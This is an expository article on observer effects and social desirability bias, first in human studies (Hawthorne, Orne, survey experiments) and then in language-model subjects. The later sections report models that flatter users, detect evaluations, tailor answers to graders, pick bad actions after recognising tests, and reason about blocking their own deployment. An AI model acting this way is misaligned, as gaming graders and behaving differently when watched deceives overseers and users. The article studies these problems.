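# The Hawthorne effect and social desirability bias in language-model subjects

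## Observer effects and socially desirable answering in human research

People sometimes behave differently because they know they are being studied. They may work harder while a researcher watches, act on a guess about what the researcher hopes to find, or describe themselves as more generous than they are. Psychologists study these changes under the names Hawthorne effect, demand characteristics and social desirability bias, and have argued about all of them for decades. The debate now extends to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because researchers give them questionnaires, games and classic experiments. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and then write replies.

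In the naming game, two players drawn at random from a population each choose a word. They are rewarded if the words match and penalised if they differ. Players who follow a few simple rules end up sharing one word, even though nobody directs the group. Ashery and colleagues used language models as the players and reported that shared conventions emerged there as well. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that an observer could not tell this outcome from data leakage. The naming game and its usual outcome are well known, and both may have appeared in a model's training text. A model that recognises the game could then reproduce the behaviour described there, and the population would converge whether or not any convention had emerged from the play.

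In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that recognising a game does not prove that a model acts on the recognition, since it may still take its instructions literally. They added that an agent has to adapt to the words used around it, which change during the game. They also cited the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Language models playing it behave neither like typical people nor like players who know the game and always cooperate. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because recognising an experiment could influence only some of a model's choices.

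A prompt is the text that a researcher gives to the model, and a persona is the part of the prompt that describes the person or character the model should answer as. An agent is a language model that acts in a task or game over many steps and sees the results of its actions. An AI-society simulation is an experiment in which several agents interact and researchers measure their collective behaviour. A silicon sample is a set of answers that a model gives under many personas and that researchers use in place of answers from human respondents. In all these cases the model is a language-model subject, meaning that its outputs are the data. Some researchers study it to learn about people (stand-in use), others to learn about the model itself. Post-training is further training that turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that gives approved answers. The "leakage" in the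 naming-game dispute is more often called contamination, which means that a study's materials or results are in a model's training data.

### Being watched, guessing the aim, looking good

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because subjects know they are being observed or studied, even if they do not know why. For example, a nurse might wash her hands more often because someone with a clipboard is standing in the ward, without knowing what that person is recording.

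Demand characteristics are cues in a study that suggest to subjects what result the researcher expects. A subject who acts on these cues has made a guess about the hypothesis and wants to support it or, less often, undermine it. Social desirability bias is a shift in answers away from what is accurate and towards what is socially approved. It doesn't depend on a hypothesis and can occur outside research, as when a patient falsely tells a dentist that they floss every day.

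Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, draw the same distinctions and point out that the socially approved answer may differ from the one the researcher hopes for. For example, if a survey's designers expect to find a lot of prejudice, a respondent who wants to help them would admit to some, while one who wants to look good would not.

In practice, researchers often don't distinguish between the three. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) describes the usual social-psychological account, in which people who know they are being observed form beliefs about what the researcher expects, then change their behaviour to match because they want to conform and be well thought of. On this account, the Hawthorne effect is a combination of the other two. But one study in the review suggests that observation can change behaviour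 even when people don't know what is being studied. Ten paediatricians agreed to take part in research on communication with patients. The researchers taped consultations and handed out questionnaires, but did not tell the doctors that they were studying antibiotic prescribing. In viral cases, where antibiotics do nothing, the doctors prescribed them 46% of the time in untaped consultations and 17% of the time in those that were part of the study.

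The doctors changed what they did without knowing the hypothesis, so demand characteristics are unlikely to explain much of the change. It also isn't social desirability bias in the strict sense, because the outcome was a prescription rather than a doctor's description of their own habits. The doctors may still have wanted to look competent, a motive that can change conduct as well as answers. McCambridge and colleagues thought differences in how the information was gathered had likely biased the comparison, so the 29-point gap is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect.

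### What happened at the Hawthorne Works

The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne plant in Cicero, outside Chicago, where Western Electric made telephone equipment for AT&T with about 35,000 employees. In 1924 the US National Research Council began experiments there to find out whether better lighting made workers more productive. Engineers varied the artificial light in three rooms where women assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) and wound coils, and recorded their output. They made every change on a Monday and told the workers about it. After the first winter, only one of the three rooms stayed in the experiment. In the last phase, the engineers blacked out its windows with tape and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, the level they kept for only one day.

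Some of the researchers' observations anticipated later research. Two operators kept up their pace at 0.06 of a foot-candle, about the light of an ordinary moonlit night. On other occasions an electrician pretended to change the lighting but put in bulbs of the same power, and the women then commented on whether they preferred the old light or the new.

The better-known study came next and ran for 270 weeks, from April 1927 to June 1932. Five women assembled relays in a separate test room while the researchers varied their working conditions over 24 periods. They introduced a group piece rate, added and lengthened rest pauses, cut half an hour from the working day, moved to a five-day week and, in the twelfth period, withdrew the rest pauses and the shorter week. Some of the changes were unplanned, because the Depression determined working hours in the later periods. Two of the five women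 left the group in January 1928 and were replaced.

Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, traces the term to a chapter on field experiments that the psychologist John French wrote for a 1953 methods textbook, rather than to either study. French attributed "marked increases in production" solely to the special social position and treatment of the women in the test room. As evidence he cited the official 1939 account, whose statistics are limited to simple correlations between pairs of variables. Output fell about 4% below its trend in the twelfth period, when the rest pauses ended, but several later textbooks wrongly report that it rose whatever the researchers did and kept rising when the original bad conditions returned.

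According to Scientific American's *The Hawthorne effect*, Henry Landsberger concluded as early as 1958 that the effect originated in its creators' bias. Franke and Kaul (1978) were the first to analyse the relay data with modern statistics. In *The Hawthorne Experiments*, they found that the experimental variables accounted for about 90% of the variance in output, leaving little to be explained by the workers' feelings about being studied.

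Jones then asked the narrower question of whether change itself had raised output, whatever the change was. He defined an experimental change narrowly, as the start of one of the 24 periods, and broadly, as any of the 88 weeks in which a recorded condition altered. If the women were responding to the experiment and not to the particular rest pause or pay scheme, their output should have moved in a common direction at these points, but it did not. Under the narrow definition, each of the five core workers made slightly fewer relays an hour in the week of a change than in the week before (worker 1, for instance, went from 70.3 to 69.6).

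A raw comparison like this could hide an effect, because a shorter day or worse materials would have an influence of their own. Jones therefore estimated, for each worker, an equation of this form:

*output of the worker = conditions personal to her + conditions common to the room + d × (1 in a week of change, otherwise 0) + error*

The number *d* measures the Hawthorne effect, the part of output associated with change itself after controlling for what changed. In the basic version, the estimates of *d* were positive for some workers and negative for others, and the only statistically significant ones were negative. A second version let each woman's output depend on her own output the week before and on the current output of the others at the bench. Jones found no common effect in this version either, and concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect in the room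 whose experiments had made it famous.

Jones concedes that this test does not rule out one interpretation. The whole five years may have been a single experiment, and what mattered may have been the separate room, the friendlier supervision and the attention, which were all present from start to finish. Because there was no comparison group, the study would then provide only one observation and could not show whether those conditions had an effect.

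*Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2009) analyses data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments that nobody had analysed before and most historians thought lost. Levitt and List found them in two archives, in Milwaukee and Boston. The first winter's results match the popular account of the Hawthorne effect. Output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level and dropped back when the experiment paused. In the second round, only one room had its lights changed. Its output rose to about 20% above the starting level, but output also rose substantially in the other rooms, where the experiment had ended. In summer it fell in every room, so the drop after the first winter was probably seasonal.

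Output seemed to jump in response to changes in the lighting because all the changes fell on Mondays. It rose sharply from Saturday to Monday after a change, but it rose in the same way on Mondays when the lighting had stayed the same.

Levitt and List did find weak signs of an effect. Output was 3–4% higher during experiments than before they began, after allowance for trends and for the amount of light. This difference disappeared when they compared only observations from the same room and month, so it may reflect a slow influence of the experiment or some unrelated improvement in the one room that stayed in it. They also devised a new test, which compared how output responded to lamplight and to daylight. Both help a person see, but workers knew that the experimenters controlled only the lamps, so a stronger response to lamplight would suggest that workers were responding partly to the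 experimenters. Output did follow lamplight more closely, but the effect was weak, with a typical change in artificial light raising output by less than 1%. In the 2011 journal version, Levitt and List still call the remarkable patterns described in textbooks "entirely fictional" but allow for subtler effects.

### Studies that set out to measure the effect

The failure of the original Hawthorne example leaves open whether people behave differently when they know they are being studied. Answering that question requires comparing people who know they are in a study with similar people who do not. McCambridge and colleagues collected every published study they could find that set out to make this comparison to test for a Hawthorne effect, with behaviour as the outcome. They found nineteen studies, of which eight were randomised trials, five used weaker forms of assignment and six were observational.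 All but one came from the health sciences.

Fourteen of the nineteen studies had a yes-or-no outcome, so the reviewers could compute a pooled odds ratio for them. This is the odds of the behaviour among people aware of being studied divided by the odds among the rest. It was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). At that ratio, if half of an unobserved group would do something, about 54% of an observed group would. The reviewers attributed 93% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. In the five randomised trials, which were the best-controlled studies, the ratio was 1.06, and the confidence interval included 1, the value for no effect. The ratio was 1.21 in the eight studies where people knew somebody was observing them and 1.07 in the six where they only answered questions about their behaviour.

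Some of the individual results are worth having in view, because no average describes them well.

| Who was studied | What made them aware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish voters | An interview before the election instead of after it | 95% voted, against 93% |
| Academic peer reviewers | Knowing that their reviews were part of a study | No difference in quality |
| Intensive-care clinicians | Announcement of a study of hand hygiene | Use of hand rub at 45% of occasions, against 29% under covert observation |
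| Outpatient clinicians | Researchers sitting in on consultations | Patients reported 13% better care, and the gain was gone after 10 to 15 consultations |
| Men considering a prostate test | An online questionnaire about the decision | 11 of 123 took the test, against 2 of 126 |

The outpatient result suggests that people can get used to an observer within a morning of work. Few of the studies followed anyone for long, and only two showed an effect lasting beyond six months. Both relied on self-reported smoking or drinking.

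McCambridge and colleagues also criticize, with reason, how researchers use the term. They suspect it is most often used to explain a disappointing result after the fact. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) came to the subject this way, as they describe in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. In their trial of posters and pamphlets promoting influenza vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms, uptake rose both with and without the posters, in a year when public health data showed a fall. They wondered whether taking part had affected both groups. It may have, but the trial had no unobserved group to test this against. When they searched the literature for a definition of the effect, they found that papers gave either an unclear one or none.

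Randomly varying the amount of attention is a cleaner design. McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007), in *The Hawthorne Effect*, did this inside a trial of the herbal extract ginkgo for dementia. They recruited 176 people with mild to moderate dementia and assigned half to full assessment visits at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a shortened assessment at the start and a full one at six months. Each full visit took one and a half to two hours. Participants were independently randomized to ginkgo or placebo, so the treatment did not bias this comparison.

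At six months the people with more visits scored about two points better on a 70-point test of cognition. This difference is small, but it is about what trials report for the standard dementia drugs of the time, so a researcher could mistake the effect of the visits for the effect of a drug. The people with more visits also rated their own quality of life about 1.4 points lower than the others rated theirs, on a scale from 13 to 52. Carers' ratings did not differ between the two groups.

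In this randomised comparison, people who had more contact with researchers performed better on the cognitive test but rated their quality of life lower. That fits poorly with the idea that the Hawthorne effect is people trying to look good for the researcher. McCarney and colleagues suggest that people may have answered more honestly once they had a relationship with the researcher, or that repeated testing made them more aware of their illness. They doubt that taking part improved anyone's cognition. Practice may also have raised the test scores, although they tried to limit this by changing the word lists at each visit. Participants could not be blinded to how many visits they received, and the difference in self-rated quality of life was no longer statistically significant among those who followed the schedule exactly.

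### The good subject

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to show that hypnotised people would obey requests that people in a normal state would refuse. He needed a task that ordinary volunteers would refuse, but he could not find one. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes two attempts. In the first, volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and were told to keep working until the experimenter came back. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In the second, a card told the volunteers to tear up each sheet into at least thirty-two pieces after finishing it and go on to the next. They also kept this up for hours. When asked afterwards, they said it must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

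Orne's group made the same point with a smaller demonstration. When they asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, the acquaintances asked why. Others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment got the same request and asked where to do them.

This led Orne to see subjects as active participants with a stake in the result. Volunteers tend to share the experimenter's respect for science and want the study to work, and afterwards they often ask whether they have ruined it. They try to work out what the experiment is really about and what a good subject would do. Orne called the cues that help them do this, taken together, the demand characteristics of the situation. They include campus rumour, the wording of the advertisement, the room, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment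 in between, can work out that the researcher expects a change.

The push-ups and the torn paper show compliance with instructions, which is not quite the same as helping to confirm a hypothesis, and Orne admits that these were informal trials on three or four people at a time. The panic-button experiment tests the claim more directly. Earlier researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds for hours showed disturbances of perception and thought. Orne suspected that the release forms and the emergency button caused some of these disturbances. Volunteers therefore spent four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. For one group, the session was set up like a sensory-deprivation study, including a release form and a red panic button. The ten controls spent the same time in the same room without the button, and were told they were controls. On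 13 of 14 measures, the first group shifted in the direction that deprivation was supposed to produce. Six of these shifts were significant at a lenient 10% threshold, and the overall difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups sat in view of the same one-way screen with a microphone running, so observation alone cannot explain the difference between them, which shows the effect of demand characteristics.

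Two of Orne's further remarks matter for any attempt to detect such effects. He thought that cues are most powerful when they convey the purpose effectively but not obviously. A subject who becomes fully conscious of what the experimenter wants may "lean over backwards to be honest" and err in the other direction. A study that announces its hypothesis and finds no shift might thus have missed an effect that a subtler hint would have produced. He also warned against taking subjects' word for what they had guessed. A subject who admits to seeing through the experiment spoils his own contribution, and the experimenter does not want to lose the data, so both have reason to settle on ignorance. (Orne proposed several control procedures, among them asking people who have only heard the experiment described to say what it is for.)

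### Telling people the hypothesis

If Orne's good subjects were common, telling people the hypothesis should make them more likely to behave as it predicts. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents and over 28,000 responses. They repeated five well-known political science experiments and, in each, randomly chose which respondents would learn the aim. One experiment had people choose between news items from different outlets to test whether they favour outlets friendly to their own party. Some respondents read only the instructions, some read a hint about the aim, and some read an explicit statement that the researchers expected people to choose the friendly outlet. In another version, half of those who got an explanation read the opposite prediction, with a plausible reason for it.

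What they measured was a difference between two differences:

*(treatment − control, among people who knew the aim) − (treatment − control, among people who did not)*

If respondents help the researcher, this number is positive. A drift that raises everyone's answers equally once they know the aim cancels out. The number therefore reflects only changes in the experimental effect, which a reader of the original study would worry about.

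In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, knowing the hypothesis never reliably enlarged the effect. In the first news experiment the effect shrank slightly, as it would if respondents leaned against the hypothesis like some of Orne's subjects, but the second news experiment did not repeat this. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where experienced people take surveys for pay, the bonus enlarged some effects. In an experiment on support for attacking a country that was building nuclear weapons, the effect of calling the country a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In two samples from a commercial survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference.

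Telling respondents the hypothesis is a poor test if those who weren't told have already guessed it and are inflating the effect. About a third of those who received no explanation picked the right hypothesis from a list afterwards. Mummolo and Peterson therefore checked whether people who had guessed the aim of one experiment showed larger effects in the next. The estimate was 6 points larger, with enough uncertainty that zero was quite possible. They calculated that if the full difference were real and entirely due to demand, a typical effect would be too large by two or three points. When they subtracted three points from forty published survey effects, two lost their statistical significance.

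Other evidence from behaviour in economic games points to an effect of roughly the same size. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) manipulated participants' beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations, which they call modest.

These results do not refute Orne. His subjects spent hours in a laboratory with a scientist they respected, whereas an online respondent meets nobody, sees only one of several conditions, and has little to go on in working out which answer would help. Many respondents also read carelessly, and large shares of those who had just read the hypothesis could not pick it out of a list a few minutes later. This inattention protects survey experiments, but researchers should not count on the same protection with a language model, which processes every word of its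 instructions. The bonus results also show that people can produce demand effects when they have a reason to. A subject must know the study's aim, want to serve it and be able to do so, and a null result can come from the lack of any one of these.

### Measuring the wish to look good

Social desirability bias has its own research tradition, which grew out of personality testing. In 1953 the American psychologist Allen Edwards asked one group of people to rate how desirable it would be for someone to fit each of 140 personality statements, and asked another group which statements described them. The correlation between a statement's average desirability and the share of people who claimed it was 0.87. The correlation alone does not show whether this is because people lie about themselves on a large scale, because traits become approved when they are useful and common, or because people work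 to acquire the traits that others approve of.

Edwards later built a scale from 39 items of a clinical questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. A person's score was the number of items they answered in the socially desirable direction. Many of these items asked about symptoms such as poor sleep or worry, so a high score could mean either that a person was hiding symptoms or that they had few.

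Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe tried to remove this confusion in 1960. They wrote 33 true-or-false statements, with no bearing on mental illness, about ordinary behaviour that is either approved but rare or disapproved but nearly universal. A high scorer claims, for example, never to gossip and always to practise what they preach. Few people can truthfully make all these claims, so a high score should indicate a need for approval. Researchers have used the Marlowe–Crowne scale ever since, often by adding it to another questionnaire and discounting the answers of high scorers.

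Neither scale shows whether people give flattering answers to impress others or because they believe them. Delroy Paulhus argued in 1984 that high scores mix impression management, the deliberate presentation of a good image to an audience, with self-deception, an overly favourable view of oneself that the person sincerely holds. His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has twenty items for each, and its usual scoring counts only extreme answers. Anonymity should make answers less flattering if people are managing an impression, but should change little if they believe what they say. Paulhus found that a public setting affected impression-management scores more than it affected self-deception scores. For the same reason, survey methods that hide any one person's answer, such as randomised response and list experiments, can help only with the part that respondents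 know to be false.

Someone who truthfully denies gossiping gets the same score on a social desirability scale as someone who lies about it, because the scale records only the claim. In 1983, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's descriptions of their own personality with descriptions by their spouses. If high desirability scores were mostly a sign of distortion, correcting for them should have brought the two descriptions closer together, but it generally moved them further apart. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scales measure real traits more than distortion, and that people who describe themselves as well adjusted and considerate are, to a fair extent, seen that way by their spouses. Spouses are not neutral judges, and the finding does not show that nobody fakes, especially when a job depends on the answers. Still, it makes a favourable self-description weak evidence of bias.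 Stronger evidence requires an independent record of what the person does, or a change in the same person's answers when the audience changes.

### How much of this is firm

Human research supports the claim that being studied changes behaviour in some settings, but it does not provide a figure that researchers could use to correct results in other settings. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect". They would replace the term with "research participation effects" and state each time what the participants experienced. They found no sign that stronger exposure to research produced larger changes.

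The explanation for the effect is even less certain. Participants may have conformed to what the researcher expected in many of the studies that found an effect, but this explanation applies just as well to many studies that found none. In one school study, yearly questionnaires were associated with changes in teenage smoking at an age when regular smokers and non-smokers were about equally common, so it is unclear which norm the pupils could have been following. The men who took the prostate test after an online questionnaire may have been thinking about the test for the first time. A question can make people consider something new even if they don't feel observed or want to please anyone.

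## Why a language model might react to being studied

Some explanations of why people react to being studied depend on feelings or wishes. Someone trying to make a good impression cares what the audience thinks and may find an honest answer embarrassing. Orne's "good subject" wants the study to succeed. Other explanations don't require feelings or wishes, such as practice on a test or a question that draws attention to something new.

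A language model could produce the same pattern of answers without embarrassment or any wish to please, in at least four ways.

### Four routes to the same answers

The simplest explanation is that the model imitates human writing. People choose what to write, post and record, so self-presentation filters the training text, as Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. If a prompt looks like a job interview, a likely continuation is what applicants say in interviews. If a supervisor enters the scene, a likely continuation has people working harder, because that is what usually happens in stories and memoirs. The output then shows a Hawthorne effect even though nothing is at stake for the model.

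The filter is incomplete because, as Horton and colleagues note, the internet also holds "stage whispers", in which people explain what they really intend. One of their parents, who runs a construction company, finds it useful to read upside down in negotiations, because people often write the price they would settle for on the paper in front of them. A model can learn from both this private conduct and public conduct, and the prompt influences which it imitates.

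Post-training is another possible cause, because it can reward approved answers. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one team changed its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of a paper. Sycophancy resembles a response to demand characteristics when the user's view is also the study's hypothesis. Post-training could encourage both sycophancy and social desirability bias, which differ because the user may hold an unpopular view. If a user calls recycling a waste of time, a sycophantic model agrees, while a model that gives socially approved answers defends recycling.

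Shapira and colleagues explain step by step how it can encourage agreement. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and some of them prefer the answer that agrees with the user. A reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices, then gives agreement a higher score. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

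*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)*

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief 40% of the time, and that every answer endorsing it scores one point more than every answer correcting it. With β = 1, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now endorses the belief 64% of the time. When training is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. If the model almost never endorsed the belief to begin with, there is little for the training to amplify.

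This mechanism probably isn't the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Training on raters' preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. An earlier stage of post-training, in which models learn from examples of instructions and good responses, had a larger effect on some measures. During that stage, scores on a test of whether models validate users and accept their premises rose from 41–53% to about 75–84%, while scores fell on a test of whether models abandon correct answers when a user argues with them.

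Language models show some deference even before post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the claim's effect on the model's probabilities separately from the model's initial preference for its own answer, because the answer changes only if the effect is large enough to offset that preference. Every base model (a model without post-training) deferred to such claims, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. When the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason, base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model did.

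Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models can defer to users, abandoning correct answers in 59–78% of cases. A difference in method may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues' simulated users went on to offer justifications and citations, and a second model judged the replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the probabilities directly.

The remaining two routes depend on what a model can infer about its situation. In paradigm recognition, the model identifies the known experiment it has been placed in. Contamination makes this possible, because the training text describes the experiment and its result. If the prompt contains enough of the experiment's name, wording or structure to match that description, the model can continue with the published result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, discusses Solomon Asch's conformity experiment,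 in which people judge the length of lines after several confederates have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group. A model that does so may be susceptible to social pressure in general, may have identified the experiment and produced what a subject is supposed to do, or may be repeating memorised statistics.

Memorised knowledge can be narrow or broad. Horton and colleagues compare a student who remembers only that both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma with one who has learned the concept behind this answer and can apply it to a new game. A model might likewise have learned the figures from one experiment, or a general script in which subjects yield to a majority.

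Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Even without knowing about a particular experiment, a model might infer from a suspiciously neat scenario that someone will grade its answer, and it may then adjust the answer to whatever the grader seems to reward. This adjustment doesn't always make the model look good. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model still in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also describes a model that often correctly identified tests of its good behaviour, reasoned at length and then chose the bad action.

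### What each route predicts

Four changes to a study can help tell the routes apart. The table gives the expected result of each change if only one route is at work.

| Route | An observer is announced | The experiment's name is removed | Invented content replaces familiar content | The model has no post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Answers shift towards how watched people behave in text | Little change | Effect persists if the situation still resembles ordinary ones | Effect persists |
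| Rewarded approval | Answers shift if the observer's preference is clear; otherwise they may already be favourable | Little change, unless the name revealed the wanted answer | Effect persists | Effect is much weaker |
| Paradigm recognition | Little change, unless the announcement helps to identify the experiment | Effect weakens, unless the materials identify it | Memorised figures disappear; a general script may survive | Effect can persist |
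| Evaluation awareness | Answers shift towards what the test seems to reward, unless the model had already inferred a test | Effect weakens if the name was the main clue | Effect persists, and may grow if the content looks artificial | Effect is probably weaker |

Telling a model that it is being observed does little to distinguish the routes, because three of them can produce a shift in its answers. A null result is also hard to interpret. The model may already give favourable answers to everyone, which leaves little room for a shift, or it may have already inferred that it is being tested, in which case the announcement adds no information.

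Removing the experiment's name is more informative, but it takes away two cues at once. "Conformity study" may help a model recall Asch, and it also indicates that the researcher is interested in conformity. Bose proposes giving the wrong name, such as by describing a conformity task as a study of anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate). If the model starts to show anchoring, it is following the label. If it still conforms, it may have recognized the task from its structure. Nobody has yet run this test on Bose's materials.

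Invented content should remove answers that depend on memorised details. For example, Bose replaces Asch's lines with strings of symbols, and real quantities with facts about made-up commodities. The new version has to differ in wording as well as in meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models generalise to similar strings of words more than to similar meanings. They asked people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate a man who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, then changed "shame" to "shave". The average human rating rose from −2.94, clearly immoral, to 0.48, while the model's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. A light rewrite may therefore leave the model's old response unchanged, and a heavy one may remove ordinary imitation as well as recall.

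The comparison with base models is hard to interpret because these models often continue a prompt instead of answering it. Yang and colleagues had to discard replies in which a model invented questions of its own, and one of Yao and colleagues' base models failed to choose any letter on up to a tenth of items. An effect may therefore be missing in a base model simply because the model didn't follow the task. A base model should still recognize published experiments, since that knowledge comes from the original training text, but recognition can only show in its answers if it can carry out the experiment.

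The routes can combine. A model might recognise a personality questionnaire, predict that favourable answers earn approval, and give such answers because post-training rewarded them. The table is most useful when a researcher makes several of the changes to the same study.

### What the answers should be compared with

Whether a favourable answer is a bias depends on why the researcher asked. If the model is itself the object of study, the natural benchmark is how it behaves when nobody is studying it:

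*bias = behaviour when studied − behaviour when not studied*

In stand-in use, the benchmark is what people do. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the target of such research as the process that generates human responses, with the model as an approximation to it. The relevant difference is then

*bias = the model's answer under a persona − the answer of such people in the same study*

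Suppose a group of people floss three days a week but report five in a survey. A model that answers "five" under matching personas is a faithful stand-in for them because it reproduces their desirability bias. A model that answers "three" gives the true flossing rate but doesn't match the survey, and one that answers "seven" exaggerates the bias. If the researcher wants to know how often people actually floss, even the faithful stand-in repeats the error in the human data, and only an independent record can correct it.

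Schröder and colleagues criticize using language models as stand-ins for people, but they accept that reproducing human biases may be desirable in a simulation. They object that models' biases tend to differ from people's. Exaggeration is a particular risk. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

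Which causes of a model's reaction are a problem also depends on the purpose of the study. If the model is standing in for human participants, imitating how people present themselves is part of its purpose, but a tendency to give approved answers because training rewarded them distorts the results if it is stronger than in people. If the study is about the model itself, that tendency may be a real property of the model, provided it also appears in ordinary use.

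Recall of published results is more contentious. Horton and colleagues argue that it can be useful for a model to behave as social science predicts, as long as the science is correct. They also acknowledge that memorised results can make a fragile simulation look robust. The second point matters more when researchers use an old experiment to validate a model as a stand-in for people. If the model matched the human data by recalling them, the match gives little reason to trust its answer to a new question.

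### Demand characteristics during training

A model could also learn to act on demand characteristics during training, without any hidden goal. The text it first learns from includes papers about how developers train, grade and test models, so it can generate plausible guesses about what a grader rewards. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Graders are imperfect and may, for example, reward a confident tone or check only part of a program. An attempt that includes a guess about the grader will sometimes exploit such a flaw and outscore one that simply does the task. Training therefore makes such guesses more common, even though nobody asked for them and the model did not need to care about reward beforehand.

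Some evidence from OpenAI fits this account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning behind the company's o3 model, before any safety training. As this training went on, the model was tested on whether it behaved as intended. The share of samples in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training itself included no tests of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the trend, because in one test the model wrote more about oversight and grading over the course of training while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

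Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. This reasoning increased over training, but it did not when scoring below the threshold would block deployment. More reasoning about oversight did not always change behaviour. In a survey about seeking power, the rate of bad actions ended close to where it had started, which supports treating awareness of being studied and the response to it as separate in models, as in people.

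These results do not rule out scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, because a schemer would also have reason to think about graders. When there are no signs of a test, or the model has good evidence that nobody is grading it, a habit that depends on test cues should fade, while a hidden goal could still guide behaviour.

A more basic objection is that "recognises" and "wants" merely describe a relation between input and output. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare claims about scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues want similar scrutiny of mental vocabulary in AI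 research. A model can separate test transcripts from real conversations with high accuracy, but a spam filter also separates two kinds of text, so this ability does not establish that the model knows it is being tested.

The objection is correct about what sorting transcripts can show. Taken further, it cannot be tested, because any behaviour, including a person's, can be described as a relation between input and output. Researchers can test how general that relation is. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a habit that was rewarded in training and continues when it no longer serves any purpose, such as a style of writing that persists after the user has asked the model to stop. Flexible pursuit changes when the apparent source of reward changes.

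Højmark and colleagues devised an experiment that bears on this difference. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward one style of programming while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Both copies then received the same tasks, so cues in the prompt could not explain a difference between them. The measure was

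*grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it*

In checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, this gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The later checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether the documents implied that graders reward honesty. To check the method, the researchers compared an ordinary model with a version trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The average gap was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the other version.

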